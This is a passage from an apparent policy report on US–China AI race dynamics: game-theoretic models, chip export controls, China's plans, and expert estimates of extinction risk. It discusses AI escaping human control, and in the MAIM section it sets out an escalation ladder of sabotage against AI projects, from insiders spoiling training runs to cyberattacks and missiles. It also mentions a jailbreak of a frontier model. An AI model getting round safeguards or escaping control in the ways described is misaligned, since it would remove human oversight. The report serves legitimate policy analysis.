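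The disaster cancels out because the example uses the same *p* whether one side races or both do. The 2013 model suggests that this is wrong, since a team with no competitor would have no reason to skip precautions. Suppose the risk is 10 percent when both race but only 2 percent when one does. Pausing alone then gives −69, slightly better than the −77.5 from racing. But racing alone against a pausing rival now gives 78, which is better than a joint pause. This is a game of chicken, in which each side hopes that the other will give way. A unilateral pause becomes reasonable, but it gives the other side a reason to race.

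How widely the harm spreads also matters. *To regulate or not* (2019) models competing AI developers and assumes that the risk falls only on a developer who ignores safety, so each developer can avoid the harm by being careful, whatever its rivals do. With extinction, a rival's carelessness could kill careful developers too, so restraint is less useful to a developer acting alone and more valuable when all of them agree to it.

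### The Manhattan Trap

Some people who want the United States to race picture a crash program like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two of these advocates' assumptions for the sake of argument, and argue that the assumptions count against racing. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that states are well-informed and care above all about their own survival.

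Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt, because racing could endanger the United States in three ways. If superintelligence could cancel out China's nuclear weapons, China would have a reason to attack the American project before it was finished. A superintelligence that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it. Whoever controlled it could overpower the rest of their own country, so an American victory might end American democracy.

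They give payoffs of 10 to each side for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 each if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state needs to be only about 11 percent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same, compared with 57 percent in the example above at *p* = 10 percent. Their claim that verification could be "far from perfect" depends on the large gap between the payoffs for mutual restraint and racing. That gap reflects an assumption about how bad racing is, which a government that thinks racing is fairly safe would not accept.

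One of their own illustrations shows how a government might weigh the risks. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. A state that cares only about its survival would build superintelligence, because 10 percent is less than 20. An agreement could reverse that decision if it brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent. In this case security incentives are the obstacle to a pause, and a leader can go ahead despite believing that the extinction risk is substantial.

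The three dangers would not deter a leader equally. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a rival that thinks it can still win may prefer competing to attacking, and China appears to be in roughly that position. The concentration of power is a danger to citizens, but a president or party leader who expected to hold that power might not see it as a drawback. The argument therefore depends on how likely leaders think loss of control is.

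Their case against racing also applies only to a race for superintelligence. They say the dominant view in American politics favors a general technological lead over China instead. They think a ban on superintelligence projects would be easier to check than limits on AI in general, because such projects would need enormous data centers and would be separate from ordinary business. But companies already sell their most capable models to the public, so it may be hard to distinguish a superintelligence project from the next commercial product.

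Other papers also use self-interest to argue against racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma and objects that this view overestimates the gains from racing and overlooks how racing makes opponents more likely to race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. These arguments weaken the claim that a race is inevitable, but they don't show that the US or Chinese government sees its interests this way.

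### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also fear a race, but they argue that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of secret work. They think rivalry could lead officials to accept a more than 10 percent risk of losing control. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million. In the worked example, a state would race against a pausing rival at any risk below 5.5 percent, which is about 18,000 times Compton's limit.

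Hendrycks and colleagues base restraint on threats rather than promises. If one state tries to build superintelligence, its rivals face either an AI that nobody controls or one that their enemy controls. Both threaten their survival, so they have a reason to sabotage the project first. The researchers call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other, and claim that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

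A state might begin by spying on a project, then have insiders or hackers secretly spoil its training runs. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on the data center's cooling or power supply, and finally use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a project could protect itself. An underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They want governments to agree not to fortify data centers, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to leave themselves open to each other's missiles. They also propose building large data centers far from cities and letting rivals inspect them.

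In the worked example, sabotage reduces the reward for racing alone. At *p* = 1 percent, a state that races against a pausing rival expects a payoff of 89. If the rival can wreck the project and leave the racer with nothing, racing becomes worse than a joint pause when sabotage works more than about 55 percent of the time. This could produce a halt even between two governments that dismiss the warnings of extinction, as long as the rival believes that superintelligence would bring dominance and is willing to act.

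The argument has several weaknesses. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an unmistakable attack. Sabotage has to come before any attack, against a project that may look much like ordinary commercial research, and rivals may disagree about when it has become dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge, yet they value attacks that leave few traces. If a company blames a sabotaged training run on faulty chips, it won't learn that anyone is trying to deter it.

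Sabotage could also start a war. A few months earlier, Katzke and Futerman had counted a preemptive strike on data centers among the main reasons not to race, because a government might wrongly expect to keep the fighting limited. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. It also names two critics of the deterrence argument: Mazarr, who wrote a commentary on the strategy, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Abecassis's reply covers the changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

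MAIM has not produced a visible halt. Developers in both countries have kept building more capable models since Hendrycks and colleagues published the strategy in March 2025. Perhaps no rival has yet seen a project worth attacking, or perhaps nobody takes the threat seriously. Sabotage may also have happened without outsiders hearing of it. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and they hope it will push governments toward verification. MAIM may therefore be more a way to reach a negotiated pause than an alternative to one.

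### Simulated races

Formal models assume that players calculate well. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what people did when they acted out a race. The game, Intelligence Rising, usually has four teams. Two play governments, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among branches of AI. It does not know what the other teams are choosing, and it can keep its own moves secret. A facilitator decides what happens next. The rules include conditions under which a team wins and conditions under which everyone loses.

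Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, for a total of nearly 200 hours of play. Most groups had 8 to 12 players. In at least 39 games, some of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

Races usually developed in these games. Companies sided with their own governments, and they stressed safety to officials while often neglecting it internally. Spying was widespread, and the theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events. Teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time. When one bloc was clearly losing, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. The threat of attack was therefore real, but it often failed to prevent the race, which is a bad sign for MAIM. However, the players had not agreed on any of the safeguards that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

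Players sometimes agreed to slow down and focus on safety, usually after a government stepped in. Even then they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. Yet good outcomes almost always required coordination between competitors. This roughly resembles a stag hunt with low trust. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that an agreement protecting the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments was critical to success. Such an agreement would make losing the race less frightening, and in the models lower enmity reduces the danger.

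The games are weak evidence about real governments. The three facilitators helped design the game, ruled on the players' moves, and then wrote the paper from memory, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members already tend to worry about AI. None of the in-person games took place in China, so the finding that "China" handled risk more consistently than the United States mostly reflects how outsiders imagine the Chinese government would act.

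The game's designers also wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, and they wrote that risk into the rules. Players who knew that everyone could lose still found it hard to cooperate, which gives some support to the view that rivalry alone can block a pause. But a player who thought the danger was imaginary would still have had to play as though it were real, so the games cannot show how a president who thought the same would behave.

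## How the United States and China made AI a strategic asset, 2017 to 2026

Over about ten years, the American and Chinese governments became competitors in AI through national plans, public money and trade rules. These policies treat AI as a strategic asset, meaning a source of national power that a government tries to keep from its rivals.

### China's plans

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, citing both security and growth as reasons. It said that AI had become "a new focus of international competition" because developed countries were already building strategies around it, and that China's slowing economy needed a new source of growth. It admitted that China lacked original research, high-end chips and enough skilled people, and it set goals for three dates.

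| Year | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Be the world's main center of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The State Council wanted public money to support basic research and shared facilities, private investors to supply much of the remaining funding, and companies to choose which technologies to pursue. It offered tax breaks to small AI firms. It also ordered closer ties between civilian and military research, so that AI could help with command decisions, war games and defense equipment. Its list of problems for international study included "robot alienation", which may mean machines turning against human purposes, but in the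 near term it worried about jobs.

Eight years later, the State Council turned to promoting the use of AI. Its August 2025 opinions on *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, usually called AI Plus, set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. They also call for a nationwide "smart economy" by 2035. The opinions cover areas including farm machinery, factories, elder care and the search for foreign partners, but do not define exactly what counts as adoption.

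Under AI Plus, the State Council also promised more public funding, government purchases and long-term investment. It backed Chinese AI chips, very large computing clusters and open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. These measures would help China build more capable systems, but the targets with deadlines are for AI use.

In March 2026 China's legislature adopted a five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. According to EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, the government will expand national computing hubs, study whether to build "ultra-large-scale" clusters, and develop hardware and software that China controls. It will pay for some of this by buying computing services, and it will use larger tax deductions to encourage companies to spend more on research. One clause calls for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI".

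*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reports that China's chief economic planner still expected AI-related industries to produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030, the same figure as in 2017. But many researchers found the new plan more confident. Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted by MIT FutureTech in *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), recalls that five years earlier Chinese science officials had mainly wanted not to fall too far behind the United States.

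### American strategies

The first major American document is the *Final Report* (2021) of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who later helped write the sabotage strategy known as MAIM. The commissioners warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. They asked Congress to raise spending on non-defense AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, and wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking.

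They also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they doubted that Russia and China would obey one. But they wanted the United States, Russia and China to promise that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. They were therefore willing to limit particular uses of AI by agreement while trying to stay ahead in the technology.

In a national security memorandum of October 2024, President Biden ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. He also told the intelligence agencies to give high priority to tracking foreign operations against American AI companies, and directed the government's AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release. A presidential memorandum can't appropriate money, so the agencies had to rely on Congress for new funds.

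A month later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which can only advise Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as AI that equals or exceeds humans in every kind of thinking and would outdo the sharpest minds at any task, which is close to what most people mean by superintelligence. The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch authority and funding for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon to give the industry's orders its highest priority rating. This is the clearest call for a race in any official American document.

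The Trump administration kept the goal of winning but largely dropped the language of caution. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future of AI would be won by building, not by worrying about safety, and warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry. The speech came with no orders or funding, but American companies could tell from it what to expect from the administration.

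*Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025, set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and listed more than 90 actions for federal agencies. Many would speed up permits for data centers, remove regulations or help American companies sell AI to allied countries. Others would tighten export controls on chips and test frontier models for national security risks. The plan also supported research into how AI systems work and how to control them, so the administration had not dismissed every technical danger. It came with no large new budget because companies were expected to pay for most of the construction.

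Under both parties, these documents treat rivalry with China as a reason to move faster. A president who wanted to pause AI development would have to reverse a policy that had been bipartisan for years. But except for the Manhattan Project proposal, the documents call for a broad and lasting lead in technology more than a race to superintelligence.

### How chip controls work

Since October 2022, the United States has also tried to limit the computing power available to China. American export controls usually require a seller to get a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, before sending certain goods to certain places or customers. BIS is likely to refuse an application it reviews under a "presumption of denial", while one it reviews case by case has a real chance of approval.

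The rules also apply outside the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips using American technology, and the US government claims authority over many foreign products made that way.

BIS now sorts chips mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Other limits cover features such as how fast data moves in and out of a chip's memory, because a fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly.

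In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Three weeks later, on October 7, the first controls restricted China's purchases of the best AI chips and of the machines needed to make them. They also stopped Americans from helping Chinese factories produce advanced chips.

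Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that fell just within the limits. One of them, the H800, calculated about as fast as the chip it was based on but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. By then BIS had revised its rules to restrict such chips too. Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said the revised rules were meant to keep China from obtaining technology to modernize its military, and the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) noted that they would also make it harder for China to manufacture high-end chips. In December 2024 BIS added further controls on advanced computing and chipmaking equipment.

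In its final month, January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses to export advanced chips almost anywhere. The rule divided countries into tiers and also controlled exports of the weights of the most capable closed models. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while making it available to countries that accepted security conditions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

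### The H200 sales

Trump changed his policy on selling chips to China several times. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In July Nvidia said it would resume sales, and in August it agreed to give the US government 15 percent of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal by saying China was not even getting the third-best American chips. On December 8 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the government.

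BIS turned that announcement into a rule on January 15, 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved chips with a TPP below 21,000, including the H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A seller must show that the sale will not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity that could have made chips for them. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Sales of a chip model to China cannot exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

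Under this system, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

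Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centers in other countries. On November 16, 2026, the administration moved to close that loophole. Sellers now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million TPP. That is roughly the power of 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), in The Vanguard USA. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the work among linked data centers, according to *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), in the National Law Review. If a foreign data center starts serving Chinese companies on this scale years after buying its chips, its operator has to ask for permission then.

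Before this change, chip exports needed a license for about 40 countries and for Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on to China. It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its unused control on model weights. BIS will review applications for data center access case by case, so officials can still approve large rentals. Computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems is exempt.

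### What the chip sales imply

American chip sales to China are a problem for any explanation of American policy based on security alone. If American leaders thought that a few months' lead in AI would decide who dominated the world, they would have little reason to sell China hundreds of thousands of chips. If all 880,000 approved chips had been H200s, their combined computing power would have been more than 1,100 times the amount that now requires a license for remote access.

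There is a security argument for selling chips to China. Lutnick said in 2025 that the United States should sell enough to make Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Companies that write their software for Nvidia chips may be slower to switch to chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. Sales also give Nvidia money for research and deprive Chinese chipmakers of customers. BIS justified the change in its January rule by the need to preserve American leadership, and the cap on sales does keep China's purchases of each chip model below America's.

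But dependence takes years to build, while a Chinese company can start training models on an H200 as soon as it has installed it. Lutnick's assurance about third-best chips lasted five months, until Trump approved the H200. The Straits Times calls the H200 Nvidia's second-tier AI chip in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* investigation that found companies tied to suppliers of China's military among the approved buyers. Denying technology to that military had been a stated purpose of the controls.

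Commercial pressure explains more of this. Lau and colleagues report that the H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had cultivated a close relationship with Trump. In November 2026 Huang resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump lobbied Nvidia's board to bring him back, which a president concerned only with security would probably not have done, and the board reinstated Huang 11 days after he left.

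That same month, however, BIS disclosed in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed its release, which suggests that officials outside Commerce wanted tighter controls. Leaders of both parties in Congress also supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. US officials therefore did not agree on how much weight to give security. Security concerns limited what companies could sell, but within that limit the White House gave considerable weight to commerce.

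None of this proves that security objections to a pause are insincere. Selling older-generation chips might shorten the American lead by only a few months, while a long pause by the United States alone could erase it. But if a government is willing to give up some of its lead for money, it should also be able to give some up for safety, provided it believes the danger is real. If it refuses, that needs a further explanation, such as doubt about the danger or the value it places on growth.

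China's behavior is just as hard to explain as part of a desperate race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20, 2026, that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. Bessent had a political reason to play down the sales, but no H200s had shipped by May, which is consistent with his account. If Beijing expected superintelligence to settle the contest within two or three years, it would want every H200 it could get. Turning them down makes more sense if it expects a long competition and, after four years of changing American rules, reasonably fears that Washington could cut off its supply at any time.

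### The June 2026 suspension

In June 2026 the Trump administration showed how quickly it could act against an American AI company when it saw a security threat. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic shut off the models for all customers rather than try to sort them by nationality. This was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

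Mythos and Fable used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Fable was for the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations. The government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable's safeguards, and feared that foreigners could use the jailbreak for cyberattacks. Anthropic said officials had shown it only a narrow weakness. It objected that this weakness did not justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

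The government let selected organizations use Mythos again in late June and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to analyze and approve Fable, as Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners.

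The suspension suggests that the administration would sometimes restrain the industry despite its fear of losing to China. It took a leading American product off the market over a danger that officials considered concrete and immediate. But it mainly hurt Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the administration for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It is hard to know whether a company on better terms with the White House would have received the same order.

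The order left Anthropic free to develop better models, as a delayed release would, so it was not a pause. It was meant to keep a powerful tool away from foreigners, which officials could want without believing in any risk of extinction. It showed that the executive branch can stop the use of a frontier model within hours, without a new law from Congress. It is far less clear whether the same powers could stop a company from training one, since training a model inside the United States is not an export unless foreign staff gain access to controlled technology.

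### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The case for the United States to race China on AI depends largely on what China is trying to build. One view is that China wants to overtake the United States and reach superintelligence first. The other is that it mainly wants to spread useful AI through its factories, hospitals and government offices, and sees the most advanced models as one way to do that.

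China's plans mostly support the second view. The AI Plus targets measure adoption, and *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, which examines all 30 mentions of AI in the 2026 plan, finds that the plan focuses on putting AI to productive use. The previous five-year plan had treated AI mainly as a field of research. The new plan does mention general AI, which no major national policy document had done since a brief reference in 2023, but only in a clause with no date or budget. The phrase "exploring pathways" also suggests that officials don't yet know which approach will work. The Chinese term for general AI can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general artificial intelligence", and it doesn't necessarily imply a machine that surpasses humans at everything.

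Some evidence also supports the view that China is racing to lead in AI. In 2017 the State Council set a goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, and it has never withdrawn that goal. According to Daily Sabah's *China unveils five-year plan to 'dominate' AI, tech race* (2026), the latest plan makes technological dominance a central aim of national security. Janes, a defense publisher, reports that the plan also stresses the armed forces' shift to "intelligentized" warfare, with more AI and autonomous weapons. Some Chinese companies are much more open about their ambitions than the government is. AGI has been DeepSeek's goal since its founding, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company's ultimate aim was superintelligence.

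China's shortage of chips makes these signs hard to interpret. A country that can't match American computing clusters has good reason to emphasize adoption, whatever it would prefer. If China gained enough computing power and still put most of it into applications, that would be good evidence that its priority was spreading AI. The case that it was racing would be much stronger if it gathered its best chips and researchers into a few enormous training projects. The 2026 plan calls for studies of very large clusters, so this evidence could arrive before 2030. However, the absence of such a project from a published plan proves little, because a secret project would not appear there.

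China's military use of AI also does not establish that it is racing to build superintelligence. An army can want better drones, planning software and cyberweapons without seeking superintelligence, and a government can want a strong AI industry without believing that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world. Washington could reasonably fear Chinese military AI and still be wrong to think that China is in such a race.

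How much Beijing would give up in a pause depends on whether it mainly wants to spread AI or is racing to build more capable systems. China could carry out many of its plans for adopting AI with existing models, even if development of more capable ones stopped. A government that mainly wanted to spread AI might accept a halt if it could keep improving its products and closing its gap in chips. One that was racing would see a halt as an attempt to stop it just before it succeeded. American officials would have to find out which kind of government they face before concluding that China would reject a joint pause.

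### Does talk of a race create one?

Some researchers think talk of an AI race helped create the rivalry. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from those of running or winning one. If officials describe AI as a contest with one winner, they may stop sharing safety research, treat foreign scientists as threats and dismiss caution as weakness. The same language can lead their rivals to prepare for a contest too, even if neither government originally wanted one.

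By 2025, prominent Americans were describing a race for superintelligence that would give the winner a decisive advantage. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) argues that there is little evidence that China is pursuing such a race, and that acting as though it were could start one. Beijing would respond to an American crash program by starting its own, and the false belief could then appear to have been correct.

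The official documents give this argument some support. In 2017, the State Council justified its plan partly by pointing to the AI strategies of developed countries. In 2021, the American commission used Chinese ambitions to justify more spending. After the United States restricted chips, China put more emphasis on making its own. Its 2026 five-year plan is the first since those controls began, DigiChina notes in *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). But each government was responding to real programs and trade rules as well as to words. China had wanted technological independence long before 2022, so the controls can explain only part of its effort.

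People who see a real contest reply that the two countries would compete over AI for military and economic reasons whatever their leaders called it. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the close competition itself complicates cooperation, according to VOA. Bessent argues that the United States needs a technological lead to defend itself against Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

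The two positions are closer than they look. Washington and Beijing can compete seriously over chips, markets and weapons without racing to superintelligence, and much of the harm comes from treating that competition as proof of such a race. The American habit of calling all advanced AI "super intelligence" makes this mistake easier. When BIS announced its November rule, it called the chips in ordinary data centers "super intelligence (SI) chips". A Chinese official who took that phrase literally could conclude that the United States had already begun the race that American officials say they fear from China.

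## What experts, leaders and voters believe about extinction risk

Leaders' beliefs about how dangerous AI is affect how much of their country's lead they would give up for safety. Researchers have asked AI scientists, forecasters and American security specialists how likely AI is to kill everyone. No good survey covers the presidents, ministers and legislators who would decide on a pause, so the evidence about their beliefs comes mostly from their public statements.

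### AI researchers

The longest series of surveys, described in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, polled AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round. The respondents were 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, about 15 percent of those invited. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was higher because a minority gave very large figures.

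AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. It sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). After removing people invited by mistake, it analyzed 1,580 replies. The median answer to the same general question had doubled to 10 percent, while the mean had risen only to 18.3 percent.

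Opinion changed less than the doubling suggests. People who estimate small probabilities tend to choose round numbers such as 5 or 10 percent, so a modest change of opinion can move the median a lot. In 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In 2024, the figure was 51 percent across three versions of the question, and about a quarter of respondents gave a chance of 25 percent or more.

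Both surveys combined extinction with permanent loss of power, so neither shows how many researchers expect AI to kill everyone. Nine in ten of those invited in 2024 did not answer, and they may have been less worried than those who did. AI Impacts thinks it heard from too few people at frontier companies, which now publish less at the conferences where it found respondents. The answers also predate the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organizations' systems.

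Researchers who see a serious risk don't necessarily want to slow down. When AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster one, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one. Support for a "much slower" pace had risen from 5 to 9 percent in a year. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online in October 2026, and that nearly 40 percent wanted to slow the most advanced systems. That sample is too small to show a trend. Neither survey asked about a pause that both the United States and China would keep.

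### Forecasters and skeptics

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity, and published the results in 2023. About half were specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons. The others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. After they had exchanged arguments in teams for several months, the median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's result as "near 3 per cent", which matches only the AI specialists' median.

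Individual answers varied far more than the medians. Seven people answered exactly zero. Among the rest, estimates ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 percent at the 95th. The participants had read each other's arguments, so unfamiliarity with the case for concern can't explain most of the spread.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within a few years, and nobody can score a forecast of extinction. They also underestimated AI progress, as both groups thought a system was unlikely to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and this happened in July of that year. This is a reason to give the superforecasters' low figure less weight, although they could be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right that humans will keep control of it.

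Prominent researchers disagree widely about extinction risk, and some dismiss it almost entirely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists an estimate of less than 0.01 percent from Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, and one of 99.9 percent from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI cannot be controlled. LeCun argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers will build goals and limits into future systems. People who fear extinction reply that developers train models rather than writing their goals line by line, so they can't be sure what a model will pursue once it is more capable than they are.

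Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued against relying on such estimates in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate the chance of one. Hinton partly agrees. He told the BBC in September 2026 that "nobody knows how to estimate it", yet also called a 10 percent chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). The lack of a reliable estimate is no reason to assume that the risk is small, but it does mean that a leader can doubt the 10 percent figure without rejecting measured evidence.

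### Warnings from inside the companies

The estimates that reached the public in September 2026 were higher than the survey medians. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, agreed with his concern and put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10 percent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports Hubinger's estimate alongside two higher ones. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance at about 50 percent, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if governments do not regulate and developers do not slow down together. According to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), Paul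 Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, but loss of control need not mean extinction.

These people know the systems better than most academics do, which is a reason to listen to them, but people who speak out are not a random sample of their colleagues. This kind of selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk* found that before a public event on AI risk, a Harvard audience's median answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey fell between 40 and 60 percent, around ten times the researchers' median. The question differed slightly, and two years had passed, but much of the difference probably came from who chose to attend. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers that Portfolio cites, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This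 doesn't contradict the AI Impacts result, because someone can think extinction has a 10 percent chance and still worry more about something else, but it suggests that the danger is less prominent in most researchers' minds than the medians imply.

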